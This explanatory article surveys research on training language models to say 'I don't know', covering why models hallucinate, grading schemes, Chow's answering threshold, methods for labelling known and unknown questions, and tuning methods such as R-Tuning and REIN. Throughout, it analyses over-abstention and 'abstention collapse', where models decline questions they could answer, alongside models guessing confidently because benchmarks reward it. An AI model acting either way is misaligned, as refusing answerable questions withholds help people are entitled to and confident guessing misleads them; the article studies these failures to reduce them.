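# Training language models to say "I don't know"

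## Why language models guess, and what training them to abstain means

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time, drawing each piece from probabilities it computes from the preceding text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and people ask them for facts such as a birth date or the title of a thesis. The model almost always gives an answer, in the same fluent tone whether the answer is right or invented. Researchers call the invented answers hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

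One remedy is to train the model to abstain, which means declining a question for lack of knowledge, typically with the words "I don't know" (IDK).

### Two stages of training

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they run an enormous amount of text through a neural network and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives higher probability to the text that actually comes next. The model gets nearly all of its factual knowledge from this stage. The resulting base model continues text well but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. This stage usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example prompts and responses, and continues with methods in which people or automatic graders judge the model's own responses and training makes the better ones more likely.

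Pretraining alone produces some false statements, and Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on how many. To write only true sentences, a model must in effect tell true sentences from false ones. The researchers therefore turn the language model into a classifier that accepts a sentence as valid if the model gives it a probability above a cut-off, and test it on an equal mixture of true sentences and random errors. The model's rate of generating errors is at least about twice the classifier's error rate on this mixture, minus two correction terms that are usually small. A classifier can learn the patterns in spelling, but birthdays follow no pattern, and there are 364 wrong dates for each person's birthday.

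For arbitrary facts like these, the bound is simpler. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a base model should hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthday questions. The reasoning combines Alan Turing's idea that the share of a sample that appears only once is a good estimate of how much the sample has missed with the fact that nobody can work out a missing birthday from other birthdays.

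This result applies to calibrated base models, meaning those whose probabilities match the frequencies in their training text. The pretraining objective pushes models towards calibration. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, though it would imitate human writing very badly. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out removing the errors in post-training, and the persistence of guessing needs a separate explanation.

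### Not knowing and refusing

An assistant may also decline because a request is dangerous, which is easily confused with declining because it doesn't know the answer. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, uses "abstention" for every refusal to answer and gives three grounds for it: the question may be ambiguous or beyond what anyone could know, the model may be unsure of its answer, or the answer may violate human values such as safety and privacy. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) proposes a way to score abstention that excludes safety refusals, because including them would confuse a gap in the model's ability with a policy of refusing.

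From here on, "abstention" has only the narrower sense of declining to answer for lack of knowledge, which is the useful sense for training. Any model should refuse a request for help with a weapon, even if it knows the answer. But whether a model should say "I don't know" to a question about a minor poet depends on what that model knows. Training data for abstention therefore have to fit a particular model, because a larger model may know the answers to questions that a smaller one should decline.

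### Where the guessing comes from

Ordinary fine-tuning supplies an answer to every question, and *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) traces hallucination to this practice. The people who write the examples do not check whether the model already knows the facts in them, so training pushes the model to give some answers that it cannot produce from what it learned in pretraining. Over thousands of examples, the model learns to follow a question with a specific, confident answer, and it never sees an example in which the right reply is to admit ignorance.

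Grading also encourages guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model whose best candidate has a 30 per cent chance of being right can expect 0.3 points from answering and none from declining. At 1 per cent it can still expect 0.01. Declining does equally well only if the guess has no chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues state the general result that declining is never a test-taker's best response under such a grader, whatever it believes about the correct answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a shorter account for general readers, returns to the birthday example, in which a blind guess has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point and, over thousands of questions, a model that guesses scores higher than a careful one.

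Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine score responses only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade responses on a ten-point scale, but even there "I don't know" may score lower than a passable response containing a hallucination.

The arithmetic is more certain than how much of models' guessing it explains. Kalai and colleagues call their proof about test-takers trivial, and they argue that pressure from leaderboards keeps models guessing but do not measure this effect. OpenAI concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Ravikumar separates two ways benchmarks can encourage guessing. They do so indirectly by influencing which models developers choose to release. Some are also used for training. When developers run reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a response that declines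 to answer earns the same zero as a wrong number, so no update ever favours declining over a bad guess. He cites Kirichenko and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning for reasoning worsened abstention by 24 per cent on average over 20 datasets. This fits the account, but the result rests on only two pairs of models.

There is also some evidence that post-training makes models less well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's calibration plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities the model gave to the options matched how often those options were right, and afterwards they matched less well.

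### Four outcomes for a question

Judging whether a model abstains well requires a test of what it knows. In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers to each question from Llama-2-7b-chat, a small Meta model, and in their main experiments counted a question as known only if all ten were right. Whether a question counts as known therefore depends on both the model and the test. A looser test would count more questions as known, and so would giving the model time to reason. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" over ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before it replies, counts letters reliably.

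There are then four possible outcomes. The model can answer a known question correctly or decline it, which is over-abstention. It can decline an unknown question, which is the aim of the training, or answer it wrongly. (Under a strict test, a question the model got right nine times out of ten counts as unknown, so the model will often answer it correctly.) Cheng and colleagues call these outcomes knowledge quadrants and add the two good ones to measure success.

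Two further quantities describe the trade-off between them. Coverage is the share of all questions that the model answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Neither means much alone. For example, suppose a model knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions, and that when it answers, it gets every known question right and every unknown one wrong.

| Behaviour | Known, answered | Known, declined | Unknown, declined | Unknown, answered wrongly | Coverage | Risk |
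|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 40 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 100% | 60% |
| Declines half at random | 20 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 50% | 60% |
| Declines half, mostly unknown ones | 35 | 5 | 45 | 15 | 50% | 30% |
| Answers only its five surest | 5 | 35 | 60 | 0 | 5% | 0% |

Declining half the questions at random cuts the number of wrong answers from 60 to 30. A developer could truthfully report half as many hallucinations, even though the model has learned nothing about its own knowledge and has lost half of its correct answers. Risk shows no improvement, because it stays at 60 per cent. But risk can mislead as well, since the model in the last row makes no errors and is nearly useless. The sum of the two good outcomes is also misleading. It rises from 40 to 50 when the model declines at random, and a model that declined every question would score 60.

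On SimpleQA, a benchmark of factual questions with a single right answer, OpenAI reports that o4-mini answered 24 per cent correctly and 75 per cent wrongly and abstained on 1 per cent. For gpt-5-thinking-mini the figures were 22, 26 and 52. o4-mini was two points more accurate, but it answered 99 per cent of the questions (its coverage) and got about 76 per cent of those wrong (its risk), while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 48 per cent and got about 54 per cent of those wrong. If o4-mini had abstained at random until its coverage fell to 48 per cent, it would have given about 12 correct answers and 36 wrong ones per hundred questions. gpt-5-thinking-mini gave 22 and 26, so its abstentions fell on questions it was more likely to get wrong. Because these are different models, the comparison does not isolate the effect of any one training method. It does count against a strong reading of the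 incentive argument, since OpenAI got a model to abstain on about half of a benchmark while most scoreboards still gave no credit for abstaining.

### When answering pays

If wrong answers cost something, there is a level of confidence below which a model does better to decline. C. K. Chow published the rule in 1970, in work on machines that recognise patterns and may reject an unclear input. Let a correct answer earn $r_c$, an abstention $r_a$ and a wrong answer $r_w$, and let $p$ be the probability that the model's answer is correct. Answering earns $r_c$ with probability $p$ and $r_w$ otherwise, so it beats abstaining when

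$$p\,r_c + (1-p)\,r_w > r_a.$$

Collecting the terms in $p$ gives $p\,(r_c - r_w) > r_a - r_w$. A correct answer earns more than a wrong one, so dividing by $r_c - r_w$ keeps the direction of the inequality:

$$p > t^* = \frac{r_a - r_w}{r_c - r_w}.$$

This $t^*$ is the answering threshold. The usual scheme gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer, where λ is the error penalty, so the threshold is λ/(1+λ). With λ = 0, the scheme is the same as right-or-wrong grading, and the threshold is zero, so the model should always guess. With λ = 1, the threshold is one half, so the model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. With λ = 4, the threshold is 0.8. If a model is 70 per cent sure of an answer, the expected score for giving it is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points when λ = 1, but 0.7 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.5 points when λ = 4, so the model should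 abstain when λ = 4.

Only the threshold matters for the choice, and different rewards can share one. Half a point for abstaining and no penalty for errors also gives $t^*$ = 0.5, exactly as λ = 1 does. Read backwards, the formula gives the penalty that goes with a desired threshold $t$, namely $t/(1-t)$: 3 points for a threshold of 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for 0.75, which is a slip.)

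The rule can reorder a leaderboard. Ravikumar rescored the published SimpleQA results of eight 2024 models from OpenAI and Anthropic with λ = 1. GPT-4o fell from second place on accuracy to sixth, below Claude 3 Haiku, which attempted only a quarter of the questions. A hypothetical model that always abstained would score zero and beat all eight. A model scores above zero only if more than $t^*$ of its attempted answers are correct, and the highest share among the eight was o1-preview's 47 per cent. A leaderboard that uses this rule needs to report coverage beside the score, because a model that never answers is useless to users.

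Chow's rule sets the threshold for abstaining, assuming that $p$ is known. It describes what a rational agent would do, but a network trained on the same rewards may behave differently. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that, under certain conditions, a network that learns from these rewards by small updates drifts toward declining nearly every question, including those it can answer. This failure is called abstention collapse.

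### The training methods

Wen and colleagues found no work on abstention at the pretraining stage, so the methods all apply to a model that has already been pretrained. The simplest is refusal-aware tuning, which fine-tunes the model on questions whose target responses express uncertainty wherever the model did not know the answer. R-Tuning is an early example. Preference optimization trains on pairs of responses to the same question, with one marked as better. "I don't know" is marked as better than the model's wrong answer when the question is unknown, and the correct answer is marked as better than "I don't know" when it is known. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses and receives a ternary reward, with separate values for a correct answer, an abstention and a wrong answer.

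Each of these sets a single level of risk for the model. Cheng and colleagues also tried putting a confidence level into the prompt during fine-tuning, so that users could make the same model more or less cautious. Kalai and colleagues want test questions to state the confidence threshold and the penalty for wrong answers. Other researchers train a probe, a small classifier, on the network's internal activations to predict whether an answer will be correct, and use its prediction to decide when the model should abstain.

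Some alternatives to training a model to abstain take less effort. One is to prompt the model to reply "I don't know" when it does not know, which requires no training. Another is to use an external confidence estimator (any procedure that scores how likely an answer is to be correct) and withhold answers that score below a chosen cut-off.

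## Finding out which questions the model does not know

To train a model to decline questions it cannot answer, researchers first have to find those questions. They differ from model to model, so researchers have the model being trained answer questions that have reference answers, then sort the questions into known and unknown by the results. Every supervised or preference method starts from some version of this sorting, and different versions classify many questions differently.

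### One answer, ten answers, or disagreement among answers

The simplest rule judges each question by a single answer. Zhang and colleagues ran the pretrained model once over the whole training set and compared each prediction with the reference answer. They put the question in a "certain" set if the two matched and in an "uncertain" set if they did not. Because a pretrained model's output is hard to control, they counted a prediction as a match if the reference answer appeared in its first few tokens (word pieces), rather than requiring an exact match. For multiple-choice questions, they took the option the model rated most probable as its prediction.

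One answer is thin evidence of how firmly a model holds a fact. The ten responses per question that Cheng and colleagues sampled give a finer measure. They drew them at a temperature of 1.0. Temperature is a setting that controls how much the sampling varies: at 1.0 the model draws from its own probabilities, and lower values favour the likeliest tokens. The share of correct responses is then

$$\hat{s}(q) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \mathbf{1}\left[\,y_i \text{ contains the reference answer}\,\right],$$

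where $y_i$ is the $i$-th response to question $q$ and the bracket counts 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. The question is known if $\hat{s}(q) \geq \tau$, where τ is a cut-off that the researchers choose. Their default of ten out of ten corresponds to τ = 1.0. The price is computation. TriviaQA, the trivia collection they used, supplied 87,622 questions for training and validation and 11,313 for testing, so labelling them all took nearly a million responses.

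R-Tuning-U, a variant of R-Tuning, drops the check for correctness. Zhang and colleagues again drew ten responses, at temperature 0.7, and measured how much the answers disagreed by their entropy:

$$u(q) = -\sum_{j} p(a_j \mid q)\,\ln p(a_j \mid q).$$

Here $p(a_j \mid q)$ is the share of the ten responses that gave the answer $a_j$, and the sum runs over the distinct answers. (The paper prints a sum over all ten responses, which would count repeated answers more than once.) Entropy is 0 when all ten agree and ln 10, about 2.3, when all ten differ. The researchers labelled the half of the questions with the highest entropy "unsure" and the rest "sure". This method needs no reference answers to sort the questions, although the training targets still contain them. It also labels half the questions "unsure" regardless of how much the model knows.

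### One question under each rule

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in seven of ten responses. If R-Tuning's single answer is a random draw like the others, the question has a 70 per cent chance of being placed in the certain set. Cheng and colleagues' default labels the question unknown, though a cut-off of 0.7 or lower would make it known.

The entropy rule also depends on whether the wrong answers match each other. If all three are the same, the entropy is −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3, or about 0.61. If all three differ, it is about 0.94. Either value could lead to a "sure" or an "unsure" label, depending on how it ranks against the entropies of the other questions in the set.

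| Ten responses | Single answer | Cut-off 1.0 | Cut-off 0.5 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 correct | known | known | known | 0 |
| 7 correct, 3 the same wrong answer | known, 70% of the time | unknown | known | 0.61 |
| 7 correct, 3 different wrong answers | known, 70% of the time | unknown | known | 0.94 |
| 3 correct, 7 the same wrong answer | known, 30% of the time | unknown | unknown | 0.61 |
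| 10 the same wrong answer | unknown | unknown | unknown | 0 |

The last row shows the weakness of the entropy rule. A model that makes the same mistake every time gets the lowest possible entropy, so the rule marks its wrong answer as "sure". Entropy is also the same for seven right and three wrong answers as for three right and seven wrong.

How well this works in practice seems to depend on the questions. Zhang and colleagues tuned three models with each kind of label and compared them by average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. On ParaRel, which asks for short facts such as a person's citizenship, the entropy labels scored higher in all six comparisons. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, they scored higher in only two of six. One possible reason is that with only four options, wrong answers can vary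 less, so they are harder to detect by disagreement.

### Moving the cut-off

To test the effect of τ, Cheng and colleagues labelled the data at ten cut-offs from 0.1 to 1.0 and fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on each version. The higher the cut-off, the more questions received an IDK label. At 1.0, 55 per cent of the TriviaQA test questions received one, as did 75 per cent of those in Natural Questions, a harder set of real Google searches. As τ rose, the tuned models gave fewer correct answers and more correct refusals, and the sum of the two, which the researchers call the truthful rate, kept increasing. They conclude that a high cut-off helps the model tell what it knows from what it doesn't.

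At least part of that climb may come from the scoring. A correct answer counts as truthful whatever the question's label, and a refusal counts if the label is "unknown". Raising the cut-off can only relabel known questions as unknown, so the truthful rate for a fixed set of responses can only stay level or rise. Cheng and colleagues describe each cut-off as producing its own dataset, which suggests that the test labels changed along with the training labels. Scoring all ten models against one set of labels would separate the effect of the scoring from changes in the models' behaviour.

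Their results for preference optimization are less consistent. With labels at 0.5, the truthful rate was between 72 and 74 per cent in every configuration. With labels at 1.0, it was 76 to 78 per cent when training also included some ordinary supervised loss, and 66 per cent when it did not. The researchers attribute the drop to the model sometimes garbling its refusal sentence. They detect refusals by searching for that sentence, so some of the lost points may be refusals that the search missed.

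Under Chow's rule, the model should answer only when its probability of being right reaches a cut-off, and no finite penalty for errors justifies a cut-off of exactly 1. Ten samples also cannot measure a probability that precisely. A question the model gets right 95 per cent of the time passes the ten-out-of-ten test only about 60 per cent of the time. When it fails, the model learns to decline a question it would almost always get right.

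A model can know a fact more or less well, and any cut-off reduces this to a yes or a no. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) evaluates models without a cut-off. It gives each question a probability of error and a probability of refusal, and defines a Refusal Index as the rank correlation between the two. A model scores well if it refuses more often as questions get harder for it, whatever its overall refusal rate. Supervised tuning can't use this method directly, because someone has to decide whether the target response to each training question is an answer or "I don't know".

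### How labels go wrong

The first source of error is automatic matching, which marks "the Second World War" wrong if the reference answer is "World War II". It also marks a response that wavers between Paris and Lyon correct if the reference answer is Paris. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which this kind of matching agreed with human graders about 90 per cent of the time on TriviaQA and over 80 per cent on Natural Questions.

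A strict cut-off magnifies the effect of wrong rejections. If the matcher rejected 2 per cent of valid answers at random, a question the model always got right would still fail the ten-out-of-ten test about 18 per cent of the time. If the matcher kept rejecting the model's answer because the reference list lacked a common synonym, the question would fail every time.

Lucky guesses cause the opposite error, putting questions the model doesn't know in the "certain" set. This happens most when the sorting relies on a single answer and each question has few options. OpenLLaMA-3B, the smallest model that Zhang and colleagues used, scored 21 per cent on MMLU questions from the subjects it trained on, while random guessing among four options would score 25. If its accuracy on the training questions was similar, its "certain" set consisted mostly of lucky guesses. Zhang and colleagues also tuned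 this model to express uncertainty instead of answering the questions in the uncertain set. Afterwards it answered only 6 per cent of the test questions and got 22 per cent of those right, which is no better than guessing, so it had not learned which questions to decline.

The effect is smaller in larger models, but it doesn't vanish. LLaMA-13B scored 41 per cent on the same questions. If we assume, crudely, that it either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the four options, it knows about 22 per cent of the answers and guesses another 19 or 20 per cent correctly, so nearly half of its "known" labels would come from lucky guesses.

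Ten samples remove most luck of this kind, but they don't catch a guess the model makes consistently. For example, ParaRel includes a question about Georgi Parvanov's country of citizenship. A model that had learned only that the name looks Bulgarian could answer "Bulgaria" all ten times.

The opposite case is a fact that the model knows but rarely states. Suppose the right answer comes up in one response out of ten. A test that samples one answer will label the fact unknown 90 per cent of the time, and a test that requires at least half of the sampled answers to be correct will almost always do so. Training on these labels teaches the model to say "I don't know" about something it could have answered with a different wording or time to reason. Some researchers look for such facts in the network's internal activations, which may contain signs of a correct answer that do not appear in the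 text.

The labels are still somewhat informative. Zhang and colleagues measured the perplexity of the questions, a score of how unexpected a text is to a model, and found that it was higher for the uncertain questions in 13 of 15 combinations of model and dataset. For LLaMA-7B on MMLU, the averages were 116 for uncertain questions and 22 for certain ones, but on ParaRel they were closer, at 52 and 46. They also asked GPT-3.5 each question five times, and its answers varied more on the uncertain questions, again in 13 of 15 combinations. Because GPT-3.5 is a different model from the one they tuned, this result indicates that the uncertain questions are harder in general, but it is weaker evidence that the labels identify what the tuned model does not know.

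### Labels that describe an earlier model

Even a correct label describes the model before training, and training changes the model. Zhang and colleagues found a large change. OpenLLaMA-3B correctly answered 36 per cent of ParaRel test questions on subjects matching its training data before any tuning, and 61 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. LLaMA-13B went from 42 to 67 per cent.

The test questions were not in the training set, so the models can hardly have learned these facts from it. More likely they learned what sort of answer the questions called for, such as a country or a profession, and to give it at the start of the response, the part the matcher checks. If the same happened with the training questions, well over a third of OpenLLaMA-3B's "uncertain" labels would be wrong by the end of tuning. The model would then be told to express doubt about questions it had become able to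 answer, which can itself cause over-abstention.

For preference training, Cheng and colleagues first fine-tune the model on half of the labelled questions, then collect new responses from the tuned model on the other half. The wrong answers that the training penalises therefore come from the tuned model, while the known and unknown labels still come from the original one.

Pan and colleagues test the current model with a method that also works on a model after training. They run the model once with permission to refuse, then ask the refused questions again under a prompt that requires an answer. The second pass shows which refusals were over-abstentions given the model's present ability, but it yields only one answer per question, so lucky guesses remain a problem. To calculate a Refusal Index from these results, they assume that the hidden probabilities of refusal and error are linked as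 two correlated bell curves would be. They then find the correlation that best fits the counts of right and wrong answers among the questions the model refused and those it attempted.

### Recomputing the boundary during training

Training itself can use fresh labels if it estimates them on-policy, which means from the responses of the model as it stands at that moment. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *REIN*, do this within reinforcement learning. Their algorithm already samples a group of responses to each question and compares them, so the same group can serve as a test of knowledge. With $K$ responses to a question $x$, the label is

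$$\hat{B}_K(x) = \begin{cases}\text{within} & \text{if at least one of the } K \text{ final answers is correct,}\\ \text{beyond} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The method uses $K$ = 16. It rewards "I don't know" when the question is beyond the model's knowledge boundary and penalizes it when the question is within.

Huang and colleagues chose this generous rule because a model can fail either from a lack of knowledge or from a slip in its reasoning. If one attempt fails and another succeeds, the model had what it needed, and they want it to correct the slip instead of giving up. The rule is the opposite extreme from requiring ten correct answers out of ten. It counts a question as known even if the model gets it right only once in 16 tries, although a user who asked once would most likely get a wrong answer.

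A model may still sometimes answer a question labelled "beyond" correctly. If its chance of a correct answer is $p$ and the attempts are independent, all $K$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^K$, which is 44 per cent at $p$ = 0.05 and $K$ = 16. After 16 failures, we can be 95 per cent confident only that $p$ is below $1 - 0.05^{1/16}$, or about 17 per cent. After 64 failures the limit falls to 4.6 per cent, but this takes four times as many samples.

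Huang and colleagues measured the effect of group size on two sets of mathematics problems, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model:

| Responses per question | Label accuracy, GSM8K | Label accuracy, MATH | Coverage, GSM8K | Coverage, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 78.4% | 72.1% | 95.8% | 85.4% |
| 8 | 84.2% | 79.5% | 94.5% | 84.0% |
| 16 | 89.7% | 85.3% | 93.8% | 82.7% |

The coverage columns are a little odd. With the model held fixed, a larger group can only move questions from "beyond" to "within", so larger groups should lead to less abstention, but the trained models abstained slightly more. This may be because group size also affects the rest of the reinforcement learning.

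Counting a question as known after one correct answer in 16 tries suits GSM8K, which supplied all of the training questions, because a randomly guessed number is rarely right. The rule would suit multiple-choice questions badly. A model guessing evenly among four options would pick the right one at least once in 16 tries 99 per cent of the time, so almost every question would count as known.

Fresh labels also have a problem that fixed labels don't. An abstention is not a correct answer, so a group of only abstentions gets the label "beyond", and the abstentions earn a reward. If the model declines a question 95 per cent of the time and is right 80 per cent of the time when it does answer, only 4 per cent of its responses are correct, and a group of 16 will contain no correct answer about 52 per cent of the time. Rewarding the abstentions in those groups can make the model decline the question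 even more often. REIN's coverage of 94 per cent on GSM8K shows that this did not grow out of control in practice, and sampling the group under Pan and colleagues' answer-everything prompt would be one way to prevent it.

The same circularity may affect one of REIN's checks. Huang and colleagues drew 64 responses per question and called a question truly beyond the boundary if none contained the right answer. By this test, 80 per cent of the trained model's abstentions on StrategyQA were justified. But StrategyQA asks yes-or-no questions, and a model that was merely unsure would give the right answer within a few tries. Where an abstention was counted as justified, the sampled model must have either answered wrongly or declined all 64 times. Huang and colleagues do not specify whether the responses came from the trained model. If they did, and the model was free to abstain, its refusals would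 count as evidence that it was right to refuse.

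## Supervised tuning on relabelled questions

After researchers sort the training questions into known and unknown, refusal-aware tuning is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with some of the targets changed. What the model learns depends mainly on how they handle the unknown questions. For each one, they can keep the reference answer and add a note of doubt, replace the answer with "I don't know", or drop the question from the training set.

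### Adding doubt to an answer, or replacing it

The main form of R-Tuning keeps the reference answer in the training example. After the answer, Zhang and colleagues add the question "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?", followed by "I am sure" if the original question is in the certain set and "I am unsure" if it is in the uncertain set. They call this padding. For example, if the model does not know where Blaine Willenborg was born, the padded target still gives the right answer, Miami, but ends with "I am unsure".

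The training loss is the standard cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to each token of the target:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \log P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

Here $t_i$ is the $i$-th token of the example, and $S$ contains the positions of the answer and of the expression of certainty. $S$ excludes the question's tokens, which the model reads only as context. An example from the uncertain set therefore trains the model both to give the correct answer and to say it is unsure. Every padded answer is correct, including the ones marked "unsure", so the model can't learn when to say "unsure" from whether the answer is right. It has to use something else, such as how familiar the question looks.

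At inference, the model first answers the question. The researchers then append the same "Are you sure" question, followed by "I am", and read the probability that the model gives to the next word. Their confidence value is a weighted combination of this probability and the probability of the answer. The padded model does not abstain by itself, so somebody has to choose a confidence cut-off below which to withhold the answer.

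Zhang and colleagues judged the model by average precision. They ranked its answers from most to least confident, computed the share of correct answers at each point down the list, and averaged these shares over the points where a correct answer appears. A perfect ranking scores 100, and a random ranking scores about the same as the model's accuracy. For the in-domain test, they took the first half of each dataset's subjects and split the questions between training and testing, which left 5,575 training questions for ParaRel and 2,448 for MMLU. They trained for one pass through the data and compared the results with ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions without the expressions of certainty.

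| Model | ParaRel, R-Tuning | ParaRel, ordinary | MMLU, R-Tuning | MMLU, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 93.2 | 92.9 | 25.0 | 24.2 |
| LLaMA-7B | 93.6 | 93.3 | 59.1 | 58.2 |
| LLaMA-13B | 94.4 | 94.0 | 68.9 | 51.9 |

These results date from 2023, and the models are small and weak by current standards. R-Tuning scores higher in all six comparisons, but by less than one point in five of them. On ParaRel, the ordinary model already ranks its answers almost as well. The one large gain, 17 points for the 13B model on MMLU, is partly due to a poor baseline, because the ordinary 13B model ranked its answers worse than the 7B model did even though it got more of them right. The 3B model's scores on MMLU are close to its accuracy of 21 per cent, so its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

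The replacement variant, R-Tuning-R, trains the model to refuse. For uncertain questions, the researchers replaced the answer with one of 16 expressions such as "It is not known" or "It is impossible to answer". They list two drawbacks. The method discards correct answers that the model could have learned from. The model also outputs either an answer or an expression of doubt, never both, so nobody can adjust the cut-off afterwards.

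On the ParaRel in-domain test, the 13B model tuned this way answered 44 per cent of the questions and got 87 per cent of those right. Out of every hundred questions, it gave 38 right answers and 6 wrong ones, against 67 and 33 after ordinary tuning. It gave up about 28 right answers to avoid about 28 wrong ones, so this improves the score only if the error penalty λ is above about 1. The model chose well which questions to answer, since the original pretrained model was right on 79 per cent of them, compared with 42 per cent overall. The 7B model did much worse on MMLU, where it answered only 10 per cent of the questions and got fewer than half of those right.

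### Training on facts the model does not have

Padding still trains the model to give answers it could not give before, which Zhang and colleagues blame for hallucination. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) report in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* that the amount of harm depends on how long the training lasts. They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, on short factual questions and varied the share whose answers it did not already know. They put each question to the model in ten prompts with different worked examples, and took its most likely answer and 16 sampled answers for each prompt. They called a fact unknown only if all 170 answers were wrong. By this test, 36 per cent of their questions were unknown.

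The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. It performed best on held-out questions after five to ten epochs, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown examples from the training data made almost no difference. The harm came later, as the model went on to memorise them. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a linear model to the test accuracy after each epoch:

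$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|},$$

where $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ count the examples of each kind that the model has learned so far, and $|D|$ is the size of the training set. The fit explains 86 per cent of the variation.

The damage extends to facts the model already knew. In one run, the researchers trained the model only on unknown facts, and its accuracy on questions the original model always answered correctly fell from 96 per cent at the best stopping point to 56 per cent after 50 epochs. Those test questions were unrelated to the new facts, so the model most likely learned a habit of answering without support from what it knows.

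R-Tuning trained for only one epoch, which was probably too short for much of this to happen, though the models and settings differ and Zhang and colleagues did not report longer runs. They also tested uncertainty with a single answer per question, so they counted as uncertain many questions that Gekhman and colleagues would call known. Padding is therefore less risky than the argument against it suggests, as long as training stops early.

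Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know", in a training set that was half unknown. With the original answers, accuracy fell from 43.0 per cent at the best stopping point to 38.8 per cent after 50 epochs. With the replacements, the model answered 58.7 per cent of questions at the best stopping point and 55.6 per cent after 50 epochs, and at both points 61.8 per cent of its answers were right. At the best stopping point, that is 36 right answers and 22 wrong ones per hundred questions, against 43 and 57 without relabelling. Relabelling thus kept the accuracy of the attempted answers from falling, but the model gave about seven fewer correct answers per hundred questions. The researchers tested only this one model, and only on short questions.

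Another of their results counts against strict labelling. The best training examples were facts that the model got right with some prompts and wrong with others. Training on these half-known facts alone gave 43.6 per cent accuracy, against 40.5 per cent for perfectly known ones, and most of the gain came on test questions of the same kind. A ten-out-of-ten rule would relabel many of these examples as "I don't know", so the model would no longer practise answering them.

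*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) follows the principle, which it credits to Gekhman and colleagues, that post-training should teach a model to "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge. Meta's researchers took snippets of the pretraining data, prompted Llama 3 to write factual questions about them, sampled its responses, and used Llama 3 again to judge how informative the responses were. They used the resulting data to encourage the model to answer only what it knew and to refuse when it was unsure. They also added a limited set of labelled examples on sensitive topics, where the pretraining text is often contradictory or wrong. Drawing questions from the pretraining data has an advantage over using a trivia collection. The model was certainly trained on the relevant text, so a failure shows that it did not retain the fact or can't retrieve it.

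### What a tuned model falls back on

Relabelling works on a few thousand questions, yet the aim is for the model to decline questions it has never seen. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an explanation of how this happens. When a training example concerns something familiar, the pretrained network already links the question to the answer, and fine-tuning strengthens the link. When the example is unfamiliar, the network has no such link to use. It can still reduce its loss by learning what responses to unfamiliar questions tend to look like. The best it can do without using the content of the question is a single distribution over responses,

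$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{(x_i, s_i) \in D_{\text{unf}}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i),$$

where $D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar examples and $s_i$ is the target for question $x_i$. With cross-entropy loss, the solution is the frequency of each target among the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues call it an intelligent "blind guess", and their hypothesis is that the tuned model gives it for unfamiliar questions at test time too.

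They tested this with Llama 2 7B on MMLU, using two training sets. In both, the correct options for the familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. The correct options for the unfamiliar questions were also spread evenly in the first set, but were half B and half C in the second. If the model can't tell which option is right in the second set, guessing evenly over all four options gives an average loss of ln 4 (about 1.39), while guessing evenly between B and C gives only ln 2 (about 0.69).

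The researchers then ordered new test questions by familiarity, measured by the probability the pretrained model gave the correct option. On familiar questions, both tuned models favoured the right answer. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread across the options, and the second model's approached half B and half C. The two models differed only in the labels of their unfamiliar training examples, so those labels must have caused the difference.

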